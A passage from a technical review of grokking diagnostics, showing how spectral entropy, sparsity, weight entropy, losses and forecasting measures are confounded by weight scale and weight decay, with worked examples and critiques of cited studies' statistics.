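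$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

$\tilde H$ equals 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. If all activations grow by the same factor, the $p_k$ don't change, so $\tilde H$ doesn't change either.

Truong and colleagues claim that multiplying the weights by a constant $c$ leaves $\tilde H$ unchanged, provided that the network applies layer normalisation consistently. This condition is not quite enough for a transformer. Normalisation fixes the size of the vectors that enter the attention layer, but the query and key matrices are also scaled by $c$, which multiplies the attention scores by $c^2$. This changes the attention pattern and can change the directions in which the activations vary. It is therefore safer to rescale the weights and measure $\tilde H$ again than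 to assume that it stays the same.

They also contrast $\tilde H$ with measures of how far a network can be compressed, which they say do change under rescaling. They include in this group the entropy of a weight matrix's singular values, from DeMoss and colleagues (2024), but the formula they give normalises the singular values first, so rescaling the matrix doesn't change this measure either.

### Restricted and excluded loss

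Both losses are cross-entropies, so they depend on the size of the logits. Suppose that at $p = 113$ the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the other 112 by $m$. The loss is then $\ln(1 + 112\,e^{-m})$, which is $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for $m = 20$, 0.005 for $m = 10$, and 0.56 for $m = 5$, although the network's answer is correct in all three cases. In a homogeneous three-layer network, shrinking every weight by 21% is enough to halve $m$.

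Shrinking the logits raises restricted loss if the key frequencies already put the right answer first on every pair. If they put a wrong answer far ahead on some pairs, shrinking the logits can lower the loss, because those wrong answers get less probability. So early in training, a fall in restricted loss may partly reflect less confident predictions.

For excluded loss there is a limit on how much uniform shrinkage can explain. Multiply the logits $z_j$ by a factor $s$ and write the loss on one pair, with right answer $y$, as

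$$f(s) = \ln \sum_j e^{s z_j} - s z_y .$$

This function is convex and equals $\ln p$, the loss of a uniform guess, at $s = 0$. For $s$ between 0 and 1, it therefore can't exceed the larger of $f(0)$ and $f(1)$, and the same holds for the average over all pairs. If the logits outside the key frequencies fit the training data after memorisation, shrinking them uniformly can raise excluded loss towards $\ln 113 = 4.73$ but not past it.

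When Nanda and colleagues ablated finished networks, the loss rose above 4.73, the value for guessing uniformly among 113 answers, so the remaining logits favoured wrong answers. Uniform shrinkage of a memorised solution could not have produced that. A rise in excluded loss that stops below 4.73 is weaker evidence, because shrinkage could also produce it.

Reporting accuracy alongside each loss solves most of the problem, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not change their order. However, accuracy does not measure how far the correct logit is above the others. A normalised margin measures this by subtracting the highest wrong logit from the correct one and dividing by the standard deviation of the logits for that input pair. Theoretical papers often divide by $\|w\|^L$ instead. That also cancels a uniform change of scale, but the result rises when weight decay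 removes weights that have no effect on the output.

### Three diagnostics that depend on size

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, proposed three measures that require no knowledge of the circuit. All three depend on the scale of the weights. The main experiment trains a three-layer ReLU network, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Weights start at eight times the standard scale, and weight decay is $\lambda = 0.01$. Golechha reports that the three measures follow generalisation better than the weight norm does, including in a run where the norm rises.

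**Activation sparsity** is the share of a layer's activations that are below a threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_{ij} < \tau),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$. Shrinking the weights while keeping $\tau$ fixed has the same effect as raising the threshold. Take activations of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 with $\tau = 0.1$. Three of the five are below the threshold, so sparsity is 0.6. Halving the weights of two layers without biases divides the activations by four, and sparsity rises to 0.8 although no neuron has switched off. Golechha's list of settings gives no value for $\tau$. Counting only activations that are exactly zero would remove the dependence on scale in such a network.

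Some published runs show sparsity rising under the same conditions as grokking. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), sparsity increased when weight decay was combined with large starting weights, but with default starting weights and no decay, it stayed flat and the network did not grok. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as a way to control how sparsity develops, partly because decay shrinks the weights. When sparsity is measured with a fixed threshold, runs like these can't distinguish a change in which neurons are active from a change in how strongly they respond.

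**Absolute weight entropy** is, for one layer's weight matrix,

$$H(W) = -\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \ln |w_{ij}| .$$

It resembles Shannon's entropy, but the absolute weights don't add up to 1. Multiplying them by $c$ gives

$$H(cW) = -\sum_{i,j} c\,|w_{ij}|\,\big(\ln c + \ln|w_{ij}|\big) = c\,H(W) - c \ln c \sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}| .$$

Four weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.154. Halving them gives 0.993, and doubling them gives 0.644. Both changes lower the entropy, although neither changes the relative sizes of the weights.

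The reason is that $-w \ln w$ rises until $w = 1/e$, about 0.37, then falls, becoming negative once $w$ exceeds 1. Golechha's claim that weights which grow during training contribute more to the entropy is therefore true only below $1/e$. Shrinking all the weights in a matrix slightly by the same factor lowers the entropy if $H(W)$ is greater than the sum of the absolute weights, and raises it if $H(W)$ is less than that sum. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* includes a version of this formula that gives exactly twice the value, and that version fails all six of the paper's criteria.

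This matters for Golechha's most striking claim, that the entropy drops sharply with generalisation whether the norm is falling or rising. The starting weights can be reconstructed from the published settings. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, reran the experiment with PyTorch's default starting weights multiplied by eight. For the hidden layer of 200 by 200 weights, that means values spread uniformly between −0.566 and 0.566. Golechha derives the entropy of $N$ weights spread uniformly between $-a$ and $a$:

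$$H \approx N\left(\frac{a}{4} - \frac{a}{2}\ln a\right).$$

With $N = 40{,}000$ and $a = 0.566$ this comes to about 12,100, which fits the range of roughly 8,000 to 12,000 in Golechha's plots. The formula reaches its maximum at $a = e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, so this layer starts almost at the top of the curve, and any large change in scale lowers its entropy:

| Starting weights multiplied by | Absolute weight entropy of the hidden layer |
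|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,970 |
| 1 | 12,100 |
| 1.5 | 11,270 |
| 2 | 8,520 |

Weight decay alone would produce a plausible curve. At Golechha's learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.01$, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. If nothing else changed this layer, its entropy would still be about 11,970 after 10,000 steps and would then fall to about 8,610 by step 100,000. On Golechha's logarithmic time axis, this would look like a long plateau followed by a steep drop.

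Neither paper makes this calculation. It is an inference from the formula and the settings, and it shows that scale could account for the drop in both directions, not that it did. Golechha plots the norm of the whole network, and the hidden layer may have behaved differently. Logging the sum of absolute weights would settle the matter, because dividing each weight by that sum first turns the measure into a true entropy that ignores scale:

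$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H(W)}{\sum|w_{ij}|} + \ln \sum |w_{ij}| .$$

For the four example weights, this is 1.144 at every scale.

**Approximate local circuit complexity** measures how much the output changes when a random 10% of the weights are set to zero. It turns the logits into probabilities before and after the deletion, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose there are two possible answers, with logits of 2 and 0 before the deletion and 1 and 0 after it. The divergence is 0.067. Halving these logits lowers it to 0.026, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.006, so again a change of size in either direction can look like progress. Larger logits raise the divergence without limit only when the deletion changes which answer has the highest logit.

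The training loss also matters, and Golechha's paper is inconsistent about which one was used. The text describes cross-entropy, but the table of settings lists mean squared error, which Prakash and Martin also used. Squared error trains the outputs towards 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. A perfect fit then gives the right digit a probability of only 0.23, so the divergence compares fairly flat distributions and is a poor guide to whether the network's answers are stable. Counting how many answers change after the deletion would be simpler and not depend on the size of the outputs.

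Later work raises doubts unrelated to scale. Prakash and Martin trained the same kind of network without weight decay for ten million steps, a hundred times as long as Golechha did. Test accuracy rose, peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 0.5. (Their abstract calls this a return to chance, but chance for ten digits is 0.1.) None of the three measures clearly signalled the decline. Activation sparsity was similar at the peak and after the collapse, and Prakash and Martin object that no known cutoff tells the two apart. The weight norm rose throughout this run. Uniform growth would have lowered activation sparsity, but sparsity mostly rose, so something other than overall scale must have raised it in this case.

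The MNIST experiment may also be a poor place to test a measure of grokking. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separate a network into its final linear layer and the layers before it. They conclude that the late generalisation on MNIST is an artefact of the unusual training recipe, which first damages the network's internal features and leaves the final layer poorly matched to them. A measure that tracks generalisation in this experiment could therefore be tracking recovery from oversized starting weights.

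The table below sets out how each diagnostic responds, and what to compute if the size of the weights should not matter.

| Diagnostic | Effect of multiplying all weights by $c$ | Alternative that ignores size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Multiplied by $c$ | None |
| Gini coefficient, inverse participation ratio, share of energy in the top frequencies | None | Not needed |
| Normalised spectral entropy | None if all activations scale together; can change if attention changes | Rescale only the output matrix |
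| Restricted and excluded loss | Can rise or fall | Accuracy, or margin divided by the spread of the logits |
| Activation sparsity, fixed threshold | Rises as weights shrink | Threshold set as a fraction of the layer's mean activation |
| Absolute weight entropy | $cH - c\ln c\sum\lvert w\rvert$; can fall in both directions | Entropy of the weights divided by their absolute sum |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | Can rise or fall; approaches zero as weights vanish | Share of answers that change after the deletion |

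### Uneven shrinkage

Passing the test shows only that the diagnostic doesn't change when every weight shrinks by the same proportion. In training, the weights shrink unevenly because gradient updates restore some and not others.

Suppose that an embedding has 56 frequencies. The five key frequencies have strength 1.0, and gradient updates exactly replace what weight decay removes from them. The other 51 have strength 0.5 and receive no updates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 1$, as in Nanda and colleagues' runs, each step multiplies those 51 by 0.999. When there are only two levels of strength, $A$ for the key frequencies and $B$ for the rest, the Gini coefficient simplifies to

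$$G = \frac{5A}{5A + 51B} - \frac{5}{56}.$$

| Steps | Strength of each key frequency | Strength of each other frequency | Norm of embedding | Energy in key frequencies | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.21 | 28% | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 3.11 | 52% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 2.59 | 74% | 0.26 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 2.37 | 89% | 0.38 |
| 2,300 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.26 | 98% | 0.57 |

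The Gini coefficient rises from 0.07 to 0.57 in about 2,300 steps, and the key frequencies never change. The rise takes half as long as the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' main run, and 0.57 is within the range they found in networks that had generalised with weight decay.

In this example, shrinkage causes all of the late rise in the Gini coefficient, but plotting the coefficient alongside the norm would not reveal this. After step 1,000 the norm falls by only 13% while the coefficient more than doubles, so someone looking at the plot might conclude that shrinkage had little to do with the rise. The norm changes so little because it is a sum of squares, which the small frequencies barely affect, whereas the Gini coefficient is very sensitive to them.

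The share of energy in the top frequencies has the same weakness, and it has no obvious threshold for a finished circuit. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer that had grokked modular addition, but only about 75% in two simpler networks that had also grokked. In the example above, decay alone brings the share to 74% in 1,000 steps.

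The rising Gini coefficient can still be relevant to generalisation, because the shrinking frequencies may have been producing wrong answers. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the key frequencies put the right answer ahead of a particular wrong one by 3, but the other frequencies put the wrong one ahead by 4, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the other frequencies' contribution to the logits is proportional to their strength, it drops below 3 after about 290 steps, and the network gets the pair right from then on. The Gini coefficient is only 0.12 at that point. As it climbs to 0.57, the right answer's lead grows but the network's answer doesn't change. If everything except the key frequencies were removed, the network would get the pair right from the first step.

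### Reporting size and function separately

A single sparsity score hides which part of the spectrum has moved, so it is better to record the strength of the key frequencies and the strength of the rest as two separate curves:

$$A_{\text{key}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k \in K} F_k^2}, \qquad A_{\text{rest}} = \sqrt{\sum_{k \notin K} F_k^2},$$

where $K$ is the set of key frequencies. Neither should be divided by the total norm, since that would mix them together again. Alongside them, report what each part of the spectrum can do: test accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and training accuracy with the key frequencies removed. These are the accuracy versions of restricted and excluded loss.

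| Key strength | Other strength | Test accuracy with only key frequencies | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The circuit is growing |
| Steady | Falls | High throughout | The rest is fading around a circuit that already works |
| Steady | Falls | Low throughout | The spectrum is getting sparser without a working circuit |
| Falls | Falls by the same proportion | Steady | The whole embedding is shrinking |

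Training accuracy with the key frequencies removed helps interpret the second row. If it stays high while the other frequencies weaken, the memorised solution has shrunk but still works, so it would be premature to call the change cleanup.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) carries out the functional half of this on networks trained at $p = 31$. It ranks the input frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, keeps or removes the top $k$, and measures test accuracy for a range of $k$. It then does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, averaging over 20 draws per network. Removing any five of the fifteen frequencies could damage a network, so only a larger drop for the top-ranked ones shows that frequencies with more power in the weights matter more for the answer. The comparison also showed that two networks can both depend on their leading frequencies while one spreads that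 dependence over more of them, a difference that could easily be missed by measuring accuracy at a single $k$.

Fourier strength in the embedding can still change when the network's outputs do not. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, multiplying the first layer's weights by 2 and dividing the next layer's by 2 doubles all the first layer's Fourier strengths but leaves every output the same. Training can shift scale between layers in a similar way, so a fall in $A_{\text{key}}$ may mean only that a later layer now amplifies the signal more. Also measuring the size of the $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ terms in the logits resolves this ambiguity, because it captures the combined effect of all the layers.

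## Comparing the diagnostic with the weight norm on recorded training runs

Multiplying a checkpoint's weights by a constant shows how a diagnostic responds to uniform shrinkage, but training shrinks some weights and rebuilds others. Checkpoints from recorded runs show how the diagnostic and the norm changed during training. If the diagnostic predicts test accuracy better than the norm does, it probably carries information that the norm lacks. Recorded runs can't show what made a network generalise, because nobody intervened while they were running.

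Recorded training runs are easy to overinterpret. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares the root-mean-square weight at the grokking step across five networks of width 512. This value averages 0.0219 and varies by about 15%, which the paper presents as support for a norm threshold. But in these runs the norm dropped quickly to a low plateau and the networks grokked near the bottom of the drop, and anything that happens late in such a run happens at about the plateau's norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, freely trained networks also grok as the norm approaches a particular value, but networks held at other norms also grok, at different times.

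### What to compute

1. Log the total norm, the norm of each layer that the diagnostic reads, and any magnitude that the diagnostic divides out. These are the baselines to beat.
2. Drop the checkpoints from before training accuracy reaches 100%. Nearly everything changes while a network is memorising.
3. Add the number of elapsed steps as a baseline, and check whether changes from one checkpoint to the next also correlate.
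4. Find checkpoints with the same norm but different test accuracy, and see whether the diagnostic differs between them.
5. Fit the prediction on some runs and test it on others, including runs that never grok.

The third and fifth steps are needed because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. Suppose a run has 240 checkpoints and test accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at the 42nd. An unrelated quantity that jumps once, at the 30th, has a correlation of 0.82 with test accuracy. This correlation would be highly significant under a textbook test that counts the checkpoints as 240 independent observations, even though each quantity changed only once.

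The run is the independent statistical unit, and *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) handles this well. It divides each run's norm by its value when training accuracy first reached 100%, and combines checkpoints from the same stage of the same run into one number. It then computes a confidence interval by resampling whole runs, not individual checkpoints, 4,000 times.

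### One run in detail

In the blog post *Seeking an "Effective Loss" for Grokking in Modular Addition*, Chryseis Liu (2026) tries several of these checks on a single run. The network has 512 hidden ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 23 with weight decay $\lambda = 2$, much like the run by He and colleagues in which the norm rose. The checkpoint counts imply that the run was saved every 200 epochs up to epoch 50,000. Test accuracy first reached 95% at epoch 10,400.

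The diagnostic measures phase alignment. For each neuron $j$ and frequency $k$, the input weights form a wave with strength $|A_{jk}|$ and phase $\phi_{jk}$, and the output weights form one with strength $|B_{jk}|$ and phase $\psi_{jk}$. In a network that adds correctly, the output phase is about twice the input phase. The raw score and its scale-controlled form are

$$\ell_{\text{raw}} = \sum_{j,k} |A_{jk}|^2 |B_{jk}|^2 \cos(2\phi_{jk} - \psi_{jk}), \qquad \ell_{\text{ctrl}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{raw}}}{\sum_{j,k} |A_{jk}|^2 |B_{jk}|^2}.$$

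Multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the raw score by $c^4$ but leaves the controlled form unchanged. The table gives each measure's correlation with test accuracy. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman's does the same for ranks.

| Measure | Pearson, all 251 checkpoints | Spearman, all | Pearson, from epoch 2,200 | Spearman, from epoch 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
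| Weight norm | 0.94 | 0.12 | not reported | not reported |
| Strengths only, no phases | 0.85 | 0.12 | not reported | not reported |
| Raw alignment | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Controlled alignment | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The raw score does well, but no better than the sum of squared strengths in the row above it, which ignores phase, and worse than the plain norm. The controlled form gets close to 1 well before grokking, so from that point the raw score measures little more than size.

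The controlled form rises from 0.42 to 0.94 when Liu drops the first eleven checkpoints, about 4% of the data. This is probably because phases align while the network is still memorising, so the score climbs before test accuracy does. The weight norm's two numbers look odd for a similar reason. Of the 251 checkpoints, 199 come at or after epoch 10,400, where test accuracy has little room left to change, so the norm's Pearson correlation of 0.94 mostly reflects the difference between checkpoints before and after that point.

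Liu's checks for time trends are weaker than they look. Across 31 intervals between checkpoints around the transition, changes in the controlled form and changes in test accuracy have a correlation of 0.41. Even if those changes were independent across intervals, the 95% interval would be 0.07 to 0.67. Liu also cut the series from epoch 2,200 onward into blocks and shuffled them, which gave $p \approx 0.001$. But shuffling breaks up the single jump in each series, so almost any two quantities that jump at about the same time would pass this test. A rival score that merges all neurons into one global phase also passes, at $p = 0.007$, although Liu shows that this score can indicate strong alignment when the neurons are not aligned.

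The last check is a regression over the full run. Three baselines (the norm, the phase-free strengths and the mass of the strongest output frequency) explain 93.5% of the variance in the outcome ($R^2 = 0.935$). Adding the controlled score, which has a coefficient of −0.019, raises $R^2$ to 0.942. The partial correlation between the score and the outcome, after removing what the baselines predict, is −0.33.

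A negative value here doesn't mean that alignment hurts. With one baseline $N$, a diagnostic $D$ and test accuracy $y$, the partial correlation is

$$r_{yD\cdot N} = \frac{r_{yD} - r_{yN}\,r_{DN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yN}^2)(1-r_{DN}^2)}}.$$

With Liu's full-run values, 0.42 for the diagnostic and 0.94 for the norm, the result is negative if the diagnostic and the norm correlate above 0.44. At a correlation of 0.55, it is −0.35. The regression also includes the eleven early checkpoints that lowered the diagnostic's own correlation to 0.42. Liu didn't repeat the regression on only the later checkpoints, so we don't know whether alignment adds any information beyond the norm during the delay.

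One run is enough to provide counterexamples. This one shows that a correlation of 0.85 with test accuracy can come from size alone, and that pairing the Fourier coefficients in the wrong coordinates gives a raw score that correlates at −0.99 with the intended one. But one seed can't show how often any of this happens. Liu lists six further runs, all without weight decay, in which the controlled form correlates with test accuracy at 0.76 to 0.995. They differ in activation function, starting weights and length, and two of them reached 95% test accuracy within 600 epochs, so there was hardly any delay to explain. Liu fairly describes the main result as one observational time series.

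### When the norm contains the circuit

Even with many runs, adjusting for the norm could hide a good diagnostic. The squared norm of a layer is the sum of its squared Fourier strengths, so a growing circuit adds to it. Suppose the key frequencies' contribution to the squared norm grows from 1 to 9 while the rest stays at 4. The total rises from 5 to 13, and subtracting 4 from it gives the circuit's strength exactly. A perfect measure of the circuit would then add nothing to a regression that already contains the squared norm. He et al. saw the dominant frequencies grow while the norm rose, so even a good diagnostic could produce a gain in $R^2$ about as small as Liu's.

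Besides this overlap, such adjustments have a causal problem. If the falling norm produces the circuit, they can discard a good measurement. Controlling only for the strength of the non-key frequencies avoids the overlap but not the causal problem. An intervention avoids that problem better than a regression does. For example, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) imposes one run's recorded norm on another run with the same starting weights and data.

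### Features that grow while the norm falls

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan log absolute amounts as well as shares, which is more informative than a regression could be. Before training their 20 runs at $p = 31$, they fixed a window of 7,500 updates. Over that window, the norm of the hidden weights fell from about 130 to 57, while the norm of the output layer stayed at 5, a ceiling set by its own weight decay. The share of hidden activity that depends only on $a+b$, which they call the Fourier fraction, rose from about 0.02 to 0.115.

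Their networks have no biases, so shrinking the hidden weights uniformly by that much would have cut both the total energy of the hidden activity and the part that depends on $a+b$ to 20% of their starting values. The total energy fell to about 21%, but the part that depends on $a+b$ grew by 22–31%. The Fourier fraction therefore rose about sixfold, with a factor of about 1.3 from the growth of that part and about 4.8 from the fall in total energy. According to the paper, the gain is mostly suppression of other activity.

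This comparison only partly separates feature change from norm change. Weight decay multiplies all the hidden weights by the same number, so it can't by itself make one part of the activity grow while the norm halves. Gradient updates must have contributed to that growth. But both changes happened together under one decay setting, so the runs don't show whether the features would have formed at a constant norm. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan don't claim that the growth of the Fourier fraction causes generalisation.

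Their second diagnostic is more sensitive to the weight norm. At regular intervals, they fit a new output layer to the hidden activity using only the training pairs, then measure its accuracy on unseen pairs. This refit reached 90% by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network did. However, the fit includes a fixed penalty on large output weights. Smaller features need larger output weights, so the penalty has a stronger effect as the features shrink. They acknowledge that the early refit therefore doesn't separate a change of direction from a change of scale. Their theorems use a penalty proportional to the features' energy, which would fix this.

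The order can also reverse. In their one-block transformer at $p = 113$, the same kind of refit reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network. When they restricted the refit to the eight frequencies with the most training energy, it reached 50% accuracy 700 updates before the network.

### Predicting the remaining time

Truong and colleagues, in their paper on spectral entropy, compare seven predictors of the time remaining until grokking, $\Delta T$, over ten seeds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 with $\lambda = 1$. Using 1,436 checkpoints from before grokking, they fitted $\Delta T$ as a power law, $C x^{\gamma}$, of each predictor $x$. They prefer the gap between the current entropy $\tilde H$ and a threshold $\tilde H^* = 0.609$. They also report each predictor's correlation with $\Delta T$, whose square is the $R^2$ of a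 straight-line fit.

| Predictor | $R^2$ of power law | Correlation with remaining time | $R^2$ of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gap | 0.51 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| Entropy itself | 0.38 | 0.733 | 0.54 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.433 | 0.19 |

Entropy does better than the norm either way, but the power law makes the difference look larger than it is. The threshold is the average entropy at grokking over the same ten seeds, whereas the norm gets no fitted threshold. With straight lines, the gap has no advantage over plain entropy, and the lead over the norm shrinks from a factor of seven to a factor of three. (The paper says that the gap beats every alternative by at least 6.8 times, which contradicts its own figure for plain entropy.)

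They also predict each seed from a power law fitted to the other nine, and report an average error of 3.2%. They measure this error one step before grokking, when predicting that grokking is about to happen would be almost exactly right. The residual spread is more informative. It is about 3,000 steps, compared with an average grokking time of 14,360. A held-out seed also affects its own forecast unless the threshold is recalculated without it.

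The seven predictors don't include elapsed time. The grokking times the paper lists for five further seeds allow a rough check of whether it matters. With evenly spaced checkpoints, a straight line in elapsed steps would explain only 12% of the variance in these seeds' remaining time, so a shared time trend probably doesn't account for the entropy result. But a pooled $R^2$ depends heavily on which seeds are included, and without the one seed that took 26,500 steps, the line would explain 89%.

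Truong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.248 between norm and entropy, with a 95% interval of −0.049 to 0.050. The interval doesn't contain the estimate, so there must be an error. The reported interval matches $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{1556}$, the range expected around zero if all 1,556 pooled checkpoints were independent. An interval around the estimate on the same assumption would be −0.29 to −0.20. If the ten seeds counted as ten observations, it would be about −0.76 to 0.45. That last calculation is crude, but it shows how uncertain the pooled correlation is. It would be better to calculate the correlation within each run and then resample runs.

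Their equal-norm comparison is more convincing. In these runs the norm grows during memorisation and then levels off while entropy keeps falling, and the team finds pairs of checkpoints with nearly the same norm but very different entropy and test accuracy. Entropy therefore can't be a simple readout of the total norm. The pairs don't rule out a causal role for the norm, since a network could need a long time at a suitable norm, and two networks with equal totals can still differ layer by layer. (The team also disturbs the representations directly, which is stronger evidence than any of these fits.)

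Matching checkpoints on the grokking step instead of the norm can make two embeddings look equally complex even if they diverge with further training. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In two networks held at norms 5% apart, the rank was about 46 and 48 at the grokking step. After much longer training, it was about 42 in one and 12 in the other.

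### Forecasts for new runs

A forecast is a harder test than a correlation because the alarm rule must be fixed before the outcome is known. The usual score is the lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and grokking. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) compares the weight norm with a ratio of distances between and within answer classes in the network's second-to-last layer. Over eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the ratio triggered the alarm an average of 950 steps before grokking, and the norm triggered it 450 steps after.

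Those lead times depend on the alarm levels. The norm's alarm goes off only once the norm has fallen 25% from its value at step 3,000, and a 10% fall would have come sooner. Golwala set the levels on a single seed and kept them fixed. With the same rule, the norm's alarm came 12,600 steps early in one run on permutations of five objects, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the norm consistently lags. The ratio also uses labelled held-out examples, so test loss would be a fairer comparison than the norm. All eight runs grokked, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

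*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) includes runs that never grok. Its detector has a median lead of 1,068 steps when only correct early alarms are counted, but 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426, when every grokking run that raised an alarm is counted. On another set of seeds, with five grokking and eleven non-grokking runs, the same fixed setting produced no alarms, so it avoided false alarms but missed all five grokking runs. False alarms are also a risk for entropy. In a multilayer perceptron at $p = 41$, Truong and colleagues saw it fall from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

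The largest test is in a single-author preprint, Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs from modular arithmetic and MNIST, allowing at most 5% false alarms. On MNIST, the weight norm forecast grokking well as long as the new runs followed the same recipe as the old ones. When interventions shifted the norm independently of generalisation, the norm's median lead time fell to zero, while a probe of what the network's features represent kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps.

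The probe did not work in every setting. In the arithmetic runs, some networks had the right structure but something blocked them from generalising, and these looked further along than networks that were about to grok. No forecaster stayed within the 5% limit on these runs. A spectral probe with an apparent lead of 34,200 steps also failed on fresh runs, because it had largely been detecting Howe's interventions rather than approaching grokking.

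## Varying weight decay, including setting it to zero

The simplest way to separate the effects of the norm and the circuit is to train the same network at several values of the weight decay coefficient λ. Timing alone does little to distinguish between accounts, because they all predict an earlier rise under more decay. It is more informative to plot the diagnostic against the norm and see whether runs with different λ fall on one curve. Runs with λ = 0 also help, because under cross-entropy the norm usually keeps growing after the network has fitted its training data. A diagnostic that depends only on the norm should move in the wrong direction in those runs.

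A reasonable sweep includes λ = 0 and at least four nonzero values, each about three times the previous one. Ten seeds per value is a sensible minimum, and each seed should use the same starting weights and training pairs at every λ. Other regularisers should be off, unlike in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, where the λ = 0 runs still used 10% dropout.

The training budget has to grow as λ shrinks. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, a network that groks after 12,000 steps at λ = 0.1 needs about 120,000 at λ = 0.01. Some of the λ = 0 runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* took more than 500,000 steps to generalise, although the main analysis stops at 6,000. If a run has not grokked when the budget ends, its grokking time is longer than the budget, and leaving it out of the average makes grokking under weak decay look faster than it is. The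 median over all runs avoids this problem if more than half of them grok within the budget.

### Decay changes the pace of learning

A larger λ also makes each update count for more. Suppose every gradient step has length $u$ and is perpendicular to the weights. One training step then changes the squared norm to about $(1-2\eta\lambda)\|w\|^2 + u^2$. The norm settles where the loss and the gain cancel, which gives

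$$\frac{u}{\|w\|} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With η = 0.001, each gradient step is about 4.5% of the length of the weights at λ = 1 and 1.4% at λ = 0.1. The network with λ = 1 changes direction roughly three times as fast, so its circuit could form sooner for that reason alone. Real updates are not perpendicular to the weights or constant in length, but logging the ratio $u/\|w\|$ takes almost no compute and shows how much the rates differ. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, suggest that weight decay's effect on the effective learning rate might explain why grokking is so sudden, but they leave the question open.

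Decay also limits the size of the logits, so two networks with the same circuit but different λ can have very different restricted and excluded losses.

### A direct test of the delay formula

Truong and colleagues varied λ to test their formula for the length of the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on half the addition table modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten seeds at each of eight nonzero values of λ.

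| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm afterwards | Delay × λ | Rescaled delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 1,070 | 447 |
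| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – | – |

The last column is the delay times λ, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms. If decay alone shrank the weights, this would be $1/(2\eta) = 500$ at every λ. (It would be 1,000 with the paper's rate, which lacks the factor of 2.) The measured value falls from 625 to 434.

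Truong and colleagues count a drift of that size over a tenfold range of λ as support. They point out that the grokking time falls only sixfold where a plain 1/λ rule predicts tenfold, and they credit the norm ratio with explaining the difference. But the grokking time includes the steps spent memorising, and the rescaled delay does not. Multiplying the rescaled values back out gives the delays in the sixth column, which are inferred from their numbers. These delays fall about twelvefold, from roughly 12,100 steps to 990.

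The norm ratio makes the fit worse. Its logarithm rises from 1.94 to 2.28 (the paper calls this "compressing"), so the formula predicts that delay × λ will rise by 18%, but it falls by 18%. Across the four values of λ, delay × λ varies by a factor of 1.27 and the rescaled delay by 1.44. The sixfold figure comes mostly from memorisation, which takes about 1,100 steps at λ = 1 and under 600 at λ = 0.1.

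I would not read much into 434 being below 500, because the seeds at λ = 1 have a spread of 144. A value below 500 would mean that the network generalised before decay alone could have brought the norm down. The reported means and spreads also match what one would get by recording times every 500 steps, an interval about half as long as the delay being measured.

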